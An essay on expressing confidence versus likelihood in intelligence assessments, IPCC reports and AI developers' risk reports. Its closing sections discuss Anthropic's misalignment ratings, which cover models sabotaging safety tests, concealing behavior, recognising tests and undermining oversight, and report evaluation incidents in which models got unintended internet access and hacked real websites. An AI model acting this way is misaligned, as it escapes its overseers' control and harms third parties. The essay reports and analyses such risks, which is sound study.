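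Readers sometimes have good reason to let low confidence change their estimate of likelihood. A reader who already has a view on the question may sensibly give less weight to a report based on one untested source, and move back toward that earlier view. Jackisch's method for German intelligence has analysts make a similar adjustment by keeping low-confidence estimates close to the base rate. But if an analyst's 70 percent already allows for the weak source, a reader who sees "low confidence" and cuts the figure to 55 is counting the same weakness twice.

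Many participants also had trouble with likelihood words alone. Irwin and Mandel asked for a best estimate of what "likely" and "unlikely" mean and, after other tasks, for the lowest and highest values each word could mean. About a quarter of the 41 analysts and over half of the other participants gave inconsistent answers. The analysts' figure is imprecise because it represents only about ten people. Most participants in both groups thought numbers were more informative than words, but the analysts were about evenly split on which format they preferred, while most of the others preferred numbers.

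Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, tried to repair the problem. Participants read about three overseas military operations, estimated the probability behind each analytic judgment, and said whether they would approve or delay the operation. Duke compared four formats:

- likelihood and confidence terms in the text, with no numbers
- the same text with a table of official percentages
- a table in which the percentage range for each term depended on the confidence level
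- a likelihood term in the text, followed by a range that depended on the confidence level

The last two formats come close to quantifying confidence, since readers can see it in the width of the range. In experiments with 275 and 796 people, numbers helped participants interpret likelihood, as they had for climate reports, but not confidence. Participants did not give suitably wider ranges when confidence was lower, and their decisions did not follow the confidence level as they should have.

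In a third experiment, with 510 people, Duke told participants why the analyst was unsure, which made their approval of the operation match the confidence level more closely. The operations were hypothetical, and the result needs repeating with officials. But it fits Directive 203, which requires analysts to explain the causes of their uncertainty as well as state how confident they are.

### "Unlikely" read as weak evidence

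Readers also infer confidence from statements of likelihood. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants, comparing "unlikely", an official IPCC term, with phrases such as "there is a small possibility". People attach nearly the same probability to both, but "unlikely" draws attention to reasons something might not happen.

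In an experiment, 481 British residents read an imaginary discussion in which a climate scientist said either that a certain temperature rise was "unlikely" or that there was "a small possibility" of it. On average, people took "unlikely" to mean a probability of 24 percent and "a small possibility" to mean 19 percent. But 48 percent of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22 percent of those who read "a small possibility".

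The participants also looked at a graph showing how many climate models projected each amount of sea level rise, and chose an amount to complete the scientist's sentence. When the sentence used "unlikely", 60 percent picked an amount that none of the models had projected, compared with 11 percent when it used "a small possibility". This helps to explain the impression of disagreement, since a scientist who mentions an outcome that no model projected seems to be contradicting somebody.

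A round-table discussion may lead people to imagine a disagreement, so the researchers presented the statements as newspaper headlines to another 414 people. Readers still inferred less agreement among scientists from "unlikely". In a headline about rising temperatures in Australia, they also inferred weaker evidence. In one about falling rainfall in Africa, the effect on agreement was small, and the effect on evidence was too small to distinguish from chance.

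In a further experiment, 497 people judged pairs of statements that carry the same information, such as that warming of more than 2°C is "unlikely" and that warming of less than 2°C is "likely". They thought that more scientists would agree with the "likely" version and that it had better evidence behind it, although the evidence for both is the same.

These results suggest a problem with the IPCC's rule that a likelihood stated without a confidence level implies at least high confidence. A member of the public who reads only "unlikely" may infer that scientists disagree and have little evidence. Numbers seem to help. When Juanchich and colleagues attributed the projections to the IPCC and tested them on 802 people, a "10–33%" probability suggested more agreement than "unlikely" did. The wording did not affect how worried people were, so it is unclear whether the misreading would affect what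 they do about climate change.

### Two labels or two kinds of information?

These findings could support dropping the confidence scale. Alternatively, the problem may be the one-word labels, and readers might understand confidence and likelihood well if both were presented in another form.

Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiments with 223 officials at the National War College support the second view. In the hostage scenario, the officials read that analysts saw a 60 or 75 percent chance that the hostages were in a compound. They also read that the analysts had "little" or "a large amount of" reliable evidence, that they disagreed minimally or significantly, and that more work could or would not substantially change their assessment. The officials responded to each of these statements without any training and without seeing the words "low confidence" or "likely". The prospect of learning more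 should matter most to the decision to wait, and it affected the officials' willingness to wait twice as much as it affected any of their other answers.

The 1,000 online forecasters in the second experiment also distinguished between aspects of their own confidence. In a quarter of their forecasts, their ratings for evidence, range of opinion and openness to change differed by three points or more on a five-point scale. Different people tended to separate the ratings in similar ways on all but one of the questions, so the differences were not just noise.

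But the officials may not have fully separated likelihood from confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser measured support for a raid and did not ask the officials for their own estimates of the probability. An official who read "60 percent" and "little reliable evidence" might have lowered the 60 to 45 and opposed the raid for that reason. That official's answers would look the same as those of someone who accepted the 60 percent but objected to acting on poor evidence.

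Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge other limits. A short scenario cannot reproduce the pressures of a real decision, and the strength of a phrase like "significant disagreement" is arbitrary. People may pay little attention to a survey, although they argue that this makes a sensible pattern in the answers more impressive. A real official can question the analysts, as President Obama did about bin Laden, while a participant in an experiment has only the text.

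The evidence is therefore strongest against using labels alone. Adding a number to a likelihood label partly fixed the problem in both climate and intelligence experiments. Duke's attempt to express confidence through wider ranges failed, and only a sentence explaining the source of the doubt helped in these experiments. This evidence does not show whether readers would make better or worse decisions without information about confidence, because neither Duke nor Friedman and Zeckhauser gave one group a probability with nothing about the evidence behind it.

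### Does stated confidence predict accuracy?

Readers could learn to use confidence levels if experience showed that the levels were meaningful. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts political experts with weather forecasters. Philip Tetlock found that the political experts he studied were overconfident, so readers should discount what they said. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that the forecasters they studied accurately judged how much they knew. Nobody can tell which kind of expert they are dealing with unless the experts state explicitly how certain they are and somebody checks this against what happens.

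Researchers have often checked probability judgments against the facts. Friedman collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defense colleges between 2015 and 2023. When the officials said that a statement had a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 58 percent of the time. Ninety-six percent of them would have scored better if they had made every judgment with less certainty. The pattern was similar for questions about the present and the future, and for answers in words and in numbers. Two minutes of training improved judgments significantly.

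These were quick answers to a survey, without the sources, colleagues and reviewers that go into a finished intelligence report. Studies of finished reports are smaller, and Friedman summarizes three with conflicting results:

| Researchers | What they scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandel and Barnes | 1,514 Canadian forecasts on the Middle East | Too cautious |
| Miller | 199 judgments on nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates | Too certain at first, better later |
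| Stastny and Lehner | 99 forecasts by US analysts | Too certain on some subjects, too cautious on others |

All of this research is about likelihood, so it doesn't follow that analysts who write "high confidence" have overrated their evidence.

Little research examines whether confidence levels deserve trust. The National Intelligence University paper concluded in 2019 that years of revised guidance had failed to show that the levels accurately reflect a judgment's uncertainty. The closest recent work, *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (Manger and van der Weide, 2025), examined assessments written by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces. According to the journal's editor, more rigorous assessments were more often right, but rigor was less strongly linked to the precision of the probabilities. Assessments that called the odds "50–50" were less rigorous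 and less useful to readers. The result is encouraging because rigor is one reason to have confidence in a judgment. But rigor measures how well the trainees worked, and they might have stated high confidence in poor work.

Comparing how often high- and low-confidence judgments come true is not enough to test directly whether authors keep confidence and likelihood apart. Suppose an agency gives 100 events a 70 percent probability, half with high confidence and half with low. If its analysts have properly allowed for their weak evidence, about 35 of the 50 events in each half will happen. The confidence labels would then look worthless, even though the analysts had done everything right. If only 25 of the low-confidence events happened, the labels would be informative, but only because the analysts had not allowed for their own doubts when choosing the probability.

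The estimates in the two halves should differ in how far they move as evidence comes in, like those for the tested and untested coins. After a few months of further work, the high-confidence estimates should still be near 70 percent, while many of the low-confidence ones should have moved well above or below it. To check this, an agency would have to keep every revision of an estimate along with its original confidence level. The IPCC's reports might also work for this check, since successive assessments return to many of the same questions and have used the same guidance since 2010. A researcher could compare how often later authors reversed or substantially changed "medium confidence" and "high confidence" findings, allowing for old findings that authors left alone because nobody had studied the question since.

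## What happens to confidence labels in public disputes?

In public disputes, people often treat "low confidence" as "probably false" when they dislike a finding and omit the label when they like it. Both happened in 2025, in disputes over the CIA's judgment on the origin of Covid-19 and a military intelligence report on the bombing of Iran. President Obama had a different problem during the search for Osama bin Laden in 2011. His advisers gave him many percentages but did not separate the probability that bin Laden was in the suspected compound from their doubts about the evidence.

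### Bin Laden and the 50/50 president

US intelligence officers had followed a man they suspected of being bin Laden's former courier to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The man had told someone by phone that he was "with the same people as before", which could mean that he was working for al-Qaeda again. But the person hiding in the compound could also have been another terrorist leader, a drug dealer or a wealthy recluse. Friedman and Zeckhauser recount that about 40 intelligence reviews considered whether bin Laden was living there. At a meeting in March 2011, the president heard estimates of the probability that he was, ranging from 95 percent down to 40 percent, or 30 percent in some accounts.

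People involved used the word "confidence" for these figures. According to the journalist Mark Bowden, most of those at the meeting "seemed to place their confidence level at about 80 per cent". James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, also spoke of percentages of confidence. An adviser who said "60 percent" may have meant the odds were 60 percent, or may have put the odds at 80 percent and taken off 20 points because the evidence was circumstantial. Obama could not tell whether his advisers had already made a deduction for weak evidence or whether he should make one himself.

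President Obama complained that the discussion of whether bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound had brought "not more certainty but more confusion". He settled on about even odds, well below 69 percent, the average of the four best-known estimates (40, 60, 80 and 95 percent). To get 50 percent from those estimates, he would have had to give the lowest about three-quarters of the weight and divide the rest equally. In a 2014 interview on the public radio station WUSF, Friedman called the lowest estimates the least credible. Friedman and Zeckhauser also note that people tend to fall back on 50/50 when a question is complicated, whatever the evidence.

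John Kay's *The Point Of Probabilities* disputes that Obama meant a probability of one half by "50/50", citing his later remark that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". On this reading, Obama meant that nobody knew whether bin Laden was there and that he had to decide anyway. The IPCC tells its authors not to use "about as likely as not" to mean "we do not know". Friedman and Zeckhauser could answer that a raid makes sense only if the odds are good enough, so a president who orders one is acting on a probability whether or not he names it.

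Averaging the figures was reasonable only because the advisers had seen the same evidence, as Morell said they had. Friedman and Zeckhauser give an example where averaging would fail. Two analysts both start with a 5 percent chance that a country will attack its neighbor. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30 percent, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40 percent. If they pooled their information, both should go above 40 percent. If the two discoveries are independent signs of an attack, the combined probability is about 84 percent.

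Friedman and Zeckhauser wanted the analysts to weigh one another's credibility before the meeting, perhaps by appointing a "synthesizer" to do it, and then to give the president one probability and one account of how far it might move. They could have told him something like this:

"The chance that bin Laden is in the compound is about 70 percent. The evidence is circumstantial, and our estimates range from 40 to 95 percent because we disagree about how much to trust it. We have tried almost every practical way to learn more, so we do not expect the figure to change much in the next month."

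Seventy percent is also the average of the two middle figures, so it does not depend on the figures from the skeptics or the team leader, who may have been too attached to the case.

Bin Laden was in the compound, and US forces killed him there in May 2011. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that the confusion did not prevent what most Americans saw as a good result. But one success cannot show which adviser had the best estimate, since events with a 40 percent probability happen two times in five on average.

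### Covid-19: low confidence on both sides

In August 2021 the US intelligence agencies reported to President Biden on how the virus that causes Covid-19 first infected a person. ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021), the declassified version, said that all of them considered both natural contact with an infected animal and a "laboratory-associated incident" plausible. They disagreed about which was more likely, and some have since changed their positions.

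| | August 2021 | June 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural contact | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Four agencies and the council | Four agencies and the council |
| Laboratory-associated incident | FBI | FBI and Energy Department | FBI, Energy Department and CIA |
| Undecided | CIA and two others | CIA and one other | Apparently one agency |

In 2021 the FBI had moderate confidence in its judgment, while the agencies that favored natural contact had low confidence in theirs, mainly because the evidence did little to separate the two explanations. In a two-day exercise that June, analysts from across the agencies compared the intelligence with each explanation. Most of it was consistent with both, and they did not find the rest credible.

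The agencies assessed "with low confidence" that the first infection was "most likely" natural. This combined confidence and likelihood in one sentence, which Directive 203 had banned six years earlier. "Most likely" is also not on the directive's scale, and with only two possible explanations, it could mean a probability of 51 percent or 95 percent.

The categories were also broader than they sound. If a scientist caught the virus from a wild bat while collecting samples, that would count as a laboratory-associated incident, even if the virus had never been inside a laboratory. ODNI (2023) later reported, in a declassified document, that the FBI and the Energy Department favored this explanation for different reasons. The document listed the agencies' positions without confidence levels, so anyone who read only that version would have seen that the agencies were split, but not how weak most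 of them thought their evidence was.

In January 2025 the CIA, previously undecided, judged with low confidence that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one, and said that both remained plausible. Fortune (2025) reported that the change did not result from new intelligence. The previous director, William Burns, had asked for the report, and his successor, John Ratcliffe, released it within days of taking office.

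James Erdman, a CIA officer who had worked on an ODNI review of COVID-19's origin, told a Senate committee that many of the agency's analysts had favored a laboratory origin for years. Senators Paul and Johnson (2026) forwarded his testimony to the CIA's director. Erdman said that in late 2022, eight of the ten analysts on the question favored a laboratory origin with low confidence. He said managers told them to reassess, and in March 2023 changed the conclusion to "we may never precisely know" the origin. In November 2024, he said, senior leaders told the analysts to choose one explanation.

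Erdman testified under oath but relied partly on what other whistleblowers had told his team, and he accuses the CIA of a cover-up. His account of the last step fits one official record, a memo of January 17, 2025, in which the National Intelligence Council wrote that the CIA had decided "to more precisely define its position". An analyst who sees a 55 percent chance of a laboratory origin could honestly report either "undecided" or "more likely than not, low confidence". The CIA's public position may therefore have changed more than its analysts' estimates did.

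### "Admits" low confidence

Newspapers treated the CIA's "low confidence" label as an admission. In the headline of *CIA backs COVID lab leak theory* (Lang and Keppler, 2025), the agency "admits 'low confidence' in its own findings". But the CIA was following Directive 203, which requires analysts to state their confidence. A reader could easily think that the agency did not believe what it had published.

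Reading "low confidence" as "probably false" is wrong because it would reverse the conclusion of every agency that used the label. The CIA, which favored a laboratory origin with low confidence, would be saying that the virus probably came from nature, and the agencies that had favored nature with low confidence would be saying that it probably came from a laboratory.

Other public statements left out the confidence label. The White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025) is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19", which presents the question as settled even though the agencies were split on it. In a press release summarized in *Press Releases 2026* (2026), ODNI described research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology as "now widely viewed as the source" of a leak that began the pandemic. ODNI gave no probability or confidence level in that summary and did not say who held the view.

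### Why the German figure does not outrank the American ones

In March 2025 two German newspapers reported that the country's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had put the probability that Covid came from a laboratory accident at 80 to 95 percent. Chancellor Angela Merkel's office had commissioned the assessment but never published it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *German spy agency concludes Covid virus likely leaked from lab* (2025). The BND had reached its conclusion in 2020, as DW noted, and shared it with the CIA in autumn 2024.

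The CIA's "low" confidence, the FBI's "moderate" confidence and the BND's 80 to 95 percent cannot be ranked on a single scale, because "low" and "moderate" describe the evidence, while 80 to 95 percent describes the probability of an event. Demaneuf (2025) pointed out in *German Intel Assessment Compared to US Agencies* that the German press had reported no clear confidence level for the BND's judgment.

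The positions are easier to compare on a chart with the probability of a laboratory origin, from 0 to 100 percent, on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. The CIA gave no number, so its position is a strip along the bottom that covers everything to the right of 50 percent. The FBI's is a similar strip higher up. The BND's is a column between 80 and 95 percent that covers every level of confidence. The agency with less confidence could have the higher estimate, for example if the CIA privately put the probability at 85 percent and the FBI at 60. Agencies on opposite sides may also have similar estimates, such as 52 percent for the CIA and 48 for an agency that favors natural contact.

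Newser's *Germany's Spies* (2025) nevertheless described the BND as "in sync with the CIA" and said in a summary line that the virus had "almost certainly" leaked. The two services favored the same explanation, but nobody outside them can say whether their probabilities were close. The top of the BND's range was 95 percent, which is the lowest probability that counts as "almost certain" on the US scale.

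Demaneuf adds that the BND arrived at 50 to 80 percent from public information and at 80 to 95 percent after including classified material. At the midpoints of these ranges, the odds of a laboratory accident rose from just under 2:1 to 7:1. To justify that change, the classified material would have to be almost four times as probable if there had been an accident as if there had not. US analysts, by contrast, had found that most of their intelligence fitted both explanations equally well. The BND either had evidence the US analysts lacked or trusted evidence they did not. Readers most needed a confidence level here, because so much of the final figure depended on evidence they could not see.

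The US agencies' positions on the origin of COVID-19 may have changed again. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes the January 2025 memo, which the group obtained through a lawsuit in June 2026. Two agencies had changed their confidence levels in some judgments because of new reporting, but ODNI blacked out the agencies' names and their reasons. The memo appears to be the latest public account of all the agencies' positions. The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments* still described them as divided in June 2026. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reported that the argument over unreleased records was continuing in November.

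The CIA could have avoided much of the confusion by writing something like the following, in which the number is invented because the agency has not published one:

"We think a research-related origin is somewhat more likely than a natural one, at about 60 percent. Our confidence is low because most of the evidence fits both origins. Records of the earliest patients, or of the viruses that Wuhan laboratories held, could raise or lower this estimate substantially, but we do not expect China to provide them."

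The last two sentences draw on what the agencies said in 2021, when they named the evidence that would settle the question and judged that they would probably need China's cooperation to get it. A headline writer could still have quoted only "low", but anyone who read further would have learned why the agency was unsure.

### The first report on the Iran strikes

In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, including Fordo, where Iran enriched uranium underground. Within hours President Trump said the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's enrichment facilities. US intelligence had not yet issued a formal assessment, as Just Security pointed out.

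The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) issued its first assessment a day or two after the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and somebody leaked the findings. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025), citing two people familiar with the assessment, reported that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by only a few months. A US official told NPR that the damage to critical infrastructure at Fordo was "limited". One of the sources in The Independent (2025) said Iran had also moved some of its enriched uranium before the attack.

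A senior DIA official then described the document as "a preliminary, low-confidence assessment" that the agency would refine as more intelligence came in. The agency had not been able to examine the sites, the official added, which would give "the best indication" of the damage. Fox News (2025) noted that "low confidence" is a common label for initial assessments. The label means that the evidence is incomplete and the estimate may soon change, so it is not a reason to conclude that the estimate is probably wrong.

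Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the label to dismiss the finding. He told reporters that the report was "preliminary, it was low-confidence" (OPB, 2025). He said it had indicated "moderate to severe" damage at Fordo, and added, "we believe far more likely severe, and obliterated". He did not deny the report's findings at a June 26 press conference, according to *Hegseth defends Iran strike after initial report doubted its effect* (Air Force Times, 2025). He also changed the wording to "There's low confidence in this particular report", as quoted by Task & Purpose. The DIA had graded its own evidence, but the new wording sounds as if other people had read the report and did not trust it.

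Low confidence in an estimate of a few months does not make a longer delay more likely than a shorter one. The true delay might have been three weeks or three years. Hegseth considered only the possibility that the DIA had underestimated the damage. The lack of an inspection at Fordo also weakened the president's claim that the site was obliterated at least as much as it weakened the DIA's claim that the damage was limited.

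Hegseth had a better argument in the other reports he cited, which Just Security lists as coming from the CIA, Israel and international sources. He said they showed that the strikes had "severely damaged" the program and set it back by years. Good evidence from elsewhere can outweigh a low-confidence report, and the label is a fair warning that it might. But Hegseth would have needed to show that the other evidence was better than the DIA's.

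Part of the dispute was also about two different quantities. "Moderate to severe" described the damage to a building, and "a few months" described the delay to a program. Bombs could wreck Fordo and still delay Iran only briefly if it kept its enriched uranium and had somewhere else to process it. Vice President JD Vance had conceded that the uranium was still in Iranian hands. A single "low confidence" for the whole report could not show whether the DIA was unsure about the damage, the uranium or the time Iran would need to rebuild. A clearer summary would have separated them, for example (again with invented details):

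"Damage at Fordo is probably moderate to severe. The program will probably need months rather than years to recover, mainly because Iran moved uranium before the strikes. We have low confidence in both judgments because nobody has inspected the sites. The delay could be shorter or longer. We expect to revise this report within weeks."

The same label had different practical implications in the two disputes because the expected revision differed. Officials could learn much more about Iran by waiting a few weeks, but they could expect to learn little about Covid-19 by waiting, since the agencies expected to stay uncertain unless China cooperated. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this part of confidence responsiveness.

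### Who pays for candor

The Trump administration released a low-confidence CIA judgment on the origin of Covid-19, completed under President Biden, and five months later had to respond to a low-confidence DIA judgment on Iran. The White House presented a laboratory leak as the true origin of the pandemic, while the defense secretary cited low confidence as a reason to discount the report on Iran. Officials may have had other evidence in each case, but the label alone cannot justify treating one finding as settled and the other as negligible.

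Assessors who state their doubts are also at a disadvantage against people who do not. Trump attached no confidence level to "obliterated", so his critics had no label to quote back at him. The BND's figure looked stronger than the CIA's partly because the newspapers reported no confidence level with it. An analyst who sees this has a reason to write "moderate" next time, which would worsen the drift toward that label that the National Intelligence University paper described.

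Omitting the label would not have protected the DIA's readers, because the leaked finding would then have been "a few months" with no warning that the estimate was provisional. If later evidence had contradicted it, the agency would have looked careless as well as wrong. The case of Iraq's weapons shows what can happen when the public sees a judgment without the doubts behind it.

A stated reason is harder to use selectively than a label. Hegseth mentioned "gaps in the information" but did not say what they were. Once people know that the missing information is an inspection of Fordo, they can ask how anyone knows the site was obliterated.

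## How do AI risk assessments express doubt now?

Unlike the IPCC and the US intelligence agencies, AI developers have no shared vocabulary for doubt. They may add a qualifier to a risk level, raise the level to allow for their own mistakes, or treat a model as dangerous because they cannot show that it is safe. The resulting labels often mix likelihood, confidence and severity, so readers depend heavily on the accompanying explanations.

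### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rates several catastrophic risks in company-wide Risk Reports. One is misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers would reject. A misaligned model that helps run a company's research could, for instance, alter the results of safety tests and make a later catastrophe more likely.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) announced the first rating of this risk after a trial run. Anthropic rated it again in 2026 in the February *Risk Report*, the *Alignment Risk Update* for a model called Claude Mythos Preview, and the August *Risk Report*.

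| Date | Models | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mainly Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

In April the risk rose but the label stayed the same. The added comparison showed the direction of the change but not its size, so the risk might have grown by a tenth or tripled.

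The August rating also covers a narrower category. In February, Anthropic included harm from innocent mistakes that a model makes in high-stakes work. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had excluded honest mistakes by August. Narrowing a category should lower its risk or leave it unchanged, so the two labels may understate how far Anthropic's assessment moved.

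Anthropic attributed the rise to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", but added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes both passages and concludes that Anthropic was responding to uncertainty and not to new evidence.

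That contrast is too sharp, because the incidents are evidence about how well Anthropic understands its own models. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during one evaluation, and in three cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed old tests after similar trouble at OpenAI. Part of its case for safety is that it has not seen severe misalignment, and that case is weaker now that the company knows it initially missed these incidents.

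Raising the level for this reason is sound, since a risk estimate should allow for its own possible errors. But "low" could then mean either that Anthropic has found its models to be more dangerous or that it has become less sure they are safe. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), reported the new level and the incidents behind it, but not that Anthropic thought its arguments still supported the old level.

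People inside the company disagreed about the change. Before publication, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and had it check the draft for omissions. The Next Web reports that the model's 24-minute review disclosed that the decision to raise the level "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. An IPCC chapter team would have to consider such a disagreement when rating its confidence, but readers can't tell from the word "low" that anyone disagreed.

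The same review called the section candid overall but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic accepted that criticism as fair. Since a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models, its criticisms deserve more weight than its praise.

### What "low" covers

Anthropic has not published a strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium" risk, as far as thezvi could find. It did explain in August what kind of quantity it was rating. Misalignment risk is the catastrophic harm that Anthropic expects its models to cause after its safeguards have done their work. For each type of misalignment, this is the product of three numbers:

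- the probability that the misalignment occurs
- the harm to expect if it does
- the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The label therefore combines likelihood and severity, and its meaning depends heavily on the probability. Many people would call both 1 in 100 and 1 in a million "very low" probabilities. For a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people, the expected loss is 100,000 lives at 1 in 100 and 10 lives at 1 in a million.

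Anthropic was more precise about severity. In February it said that sabotage by a model could, for example, increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50 percent. If that likelihood were 2 percent, such sabotage would raise it to 3 percent or more. The executive summary has no matching figure for how likely the sabotage is.

The same summary rates four risks.

| Risk | Level in February 2026 |
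|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Chemical or biological weapons of known types | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

Only the last entry makes a separate statement about doubt. "Not negligible" puts a lower bound on the risk and doesn't express confidence. "Substantial uncertainty" comes closer to a confidence level, although it could mean that the evidence is poor or that the risk might turn out to be well above "low". Anthropic also described novel weapons as an "inherently uncertain threat model", which suggests that more study would remove little of the doubt.

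Just below these ratings, Anthropic wrote that it believed the risks were "low" for all four. Either "low" includes "very low", as the IPCC's "likely" includes "very likely", or Anthropic was using the word loosely. Anthropic also explained that it assesses both the risk its own systems add to everyone else's and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The second could be much larger, but each row of the table has one rating, and the labels do not show which risk it describes.

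### An argument made of "likely" and "unlikely"

The August case for low misalignment risk has eight main claims. In these claims, misalignment is "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of situations, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions so narrow that tests could miss them. "Covert capabilities" are a model's abilities to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on.

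| | Claim in August 2026 | What the wording expresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Likelihood |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Likelihood and severity |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Likelihood |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Likelihood and severity |
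| 5 | Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likelihood |
| 6 | They are somewhat likely to do so for unknown pervasive misalignment | Likelihood |
| 7 | Anthropic has considered enough ways for harm to occur | Adequacy of the analysis |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose is low | Risk level |

Most of the words express likelihood, but "somewhat likely" and "somewhat unlikely" are on neither the IPCC scale nor the US intelligence scale. In its one direct comparison of confidence, Anthropic was less confident in claim 4 than in claim 3, according to thezvi, presumably because narrow problems are harder to find.

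Claim 3 shows how much can depend on unstated confidence. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four weaker findings. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and, separately, on its assessment of the current ones. It judges it "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with deliberately bad training and, separately, on a review of the training that the models actually received.

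Four weak arguments can together make a strong one if they are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor starts from even odds, and that each "unlikely" finding alone would lower the probability to 20 percent and each "somewhat unlikely" finding alone would lower it to 30 percent. If the findings are independent, their effects on the odds multiply, and the four together would leave a probability of about 1 percent. If all four rested on the same observations, the probability would stay near 20 percent.

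The findings share an important assumption. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if claim 1 were false, because a model good at hiding its behavior could pass tests that it should fail. If there were a 10 percent chance that claim 1 is false, and a 30 percent chance of pervasive misalignment in that case, the overall probability would rise from about 1 percent to about 4 percent. Doubt about one premise would roughly quadruple the estimate, even though each of the four findings would look as good as before.

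On Claim 8, thezvi argues that if engineered misalignment alone poses a low risk, total misalignment risk must be at least low, so Anthropic's arguments could not have supported "very low". This objection holds if the two levels are separate bands, but not if "low" includes "very low", as the February summary seems to imply. Thezvi is inclined to call the overall risk "medium", but without definitions it is hard to tell whether this is a disagreement about the danger or about what the word means.

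Anthropic did explain where it might be wrong. The August edition lists four limitations:

- Models may be better at concealment than Anthropic believes.
- Their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.
- Models may recognize tests as tests more often than Anthropic thinks.
- Some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

In Duke's experiments, stated reasons for doubt helped readers, but confidence labels did not. All four limitations that Anthropic states also point toward higher risk, which readers could not have learned from the words "low confidence" alone.

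### When the tests stop registering progress

Anthropic states reduced confidence most plainly in its rating for automated research. The concern is that AI could do most research, including research on AI itself, and so make technology advance faster than governments and companies can adapt. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, a model crosses the threshold for this risk if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation.

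In August 2026 Anthropic rated this risk as low but wrote, in a passage that Axios quotes, that it was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports". Its most concrete tests no longer detected improvement. Once models get nearly everything right on a test, their scores look the same whether they are slightly or vastly better than their predecessors.

The February edition gives the risk level as "very low" in a table but "low" in the sentence below it. The level in the later edition is therefore an increase if compared with the table, but the same level with less confidence if compared with the sentence.

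Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems. Anthropic thought this had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It also had a newer test, in which models try to find the causes of technical problems that its staff had already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent and Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, so the test still shows differences between models. Anthropic thinks a model that scored about 85 percent could replace its research staff. It can therefore measure a model's distance from the threshold again, but the 85 percent figure is a judgment.

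Anthropic wrote that it did "not have consensus on a specific likelihood" of catastrophe if AI automated most research, and it called impacts of the size it feared "at least plausible". An IPCC team in this position could report the disagreement without giving a probability, while a US intelligence analyst should still give one and explain how weak its basis was.

### A rating corrected after the fact

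The February rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons turned out to rest on a mistake. Anthropic uses automated filters to block dangerous requests about such weapons and had described them as one of its main protections. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in the August edition that the filters had not covered the platforms where outside contractors rate and converse with its models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

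Anthropic searched this traffic with another model, which flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real-world risk.

Anthropic nevertheless changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low". The earlier assessment had left out a route to the models, and Anthropic wrote that the discovery of this gap implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It therefore seems to have changed the rating mostly because of what the gap revealed about the assessment, and less because of anything that passed through the gap.

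Aven's strength-of-knowledge rating is meant to expose unchecked assumptions like this one. It might have led someone to ask whether the filters were running everywhere, but it would not have shown them where to look.

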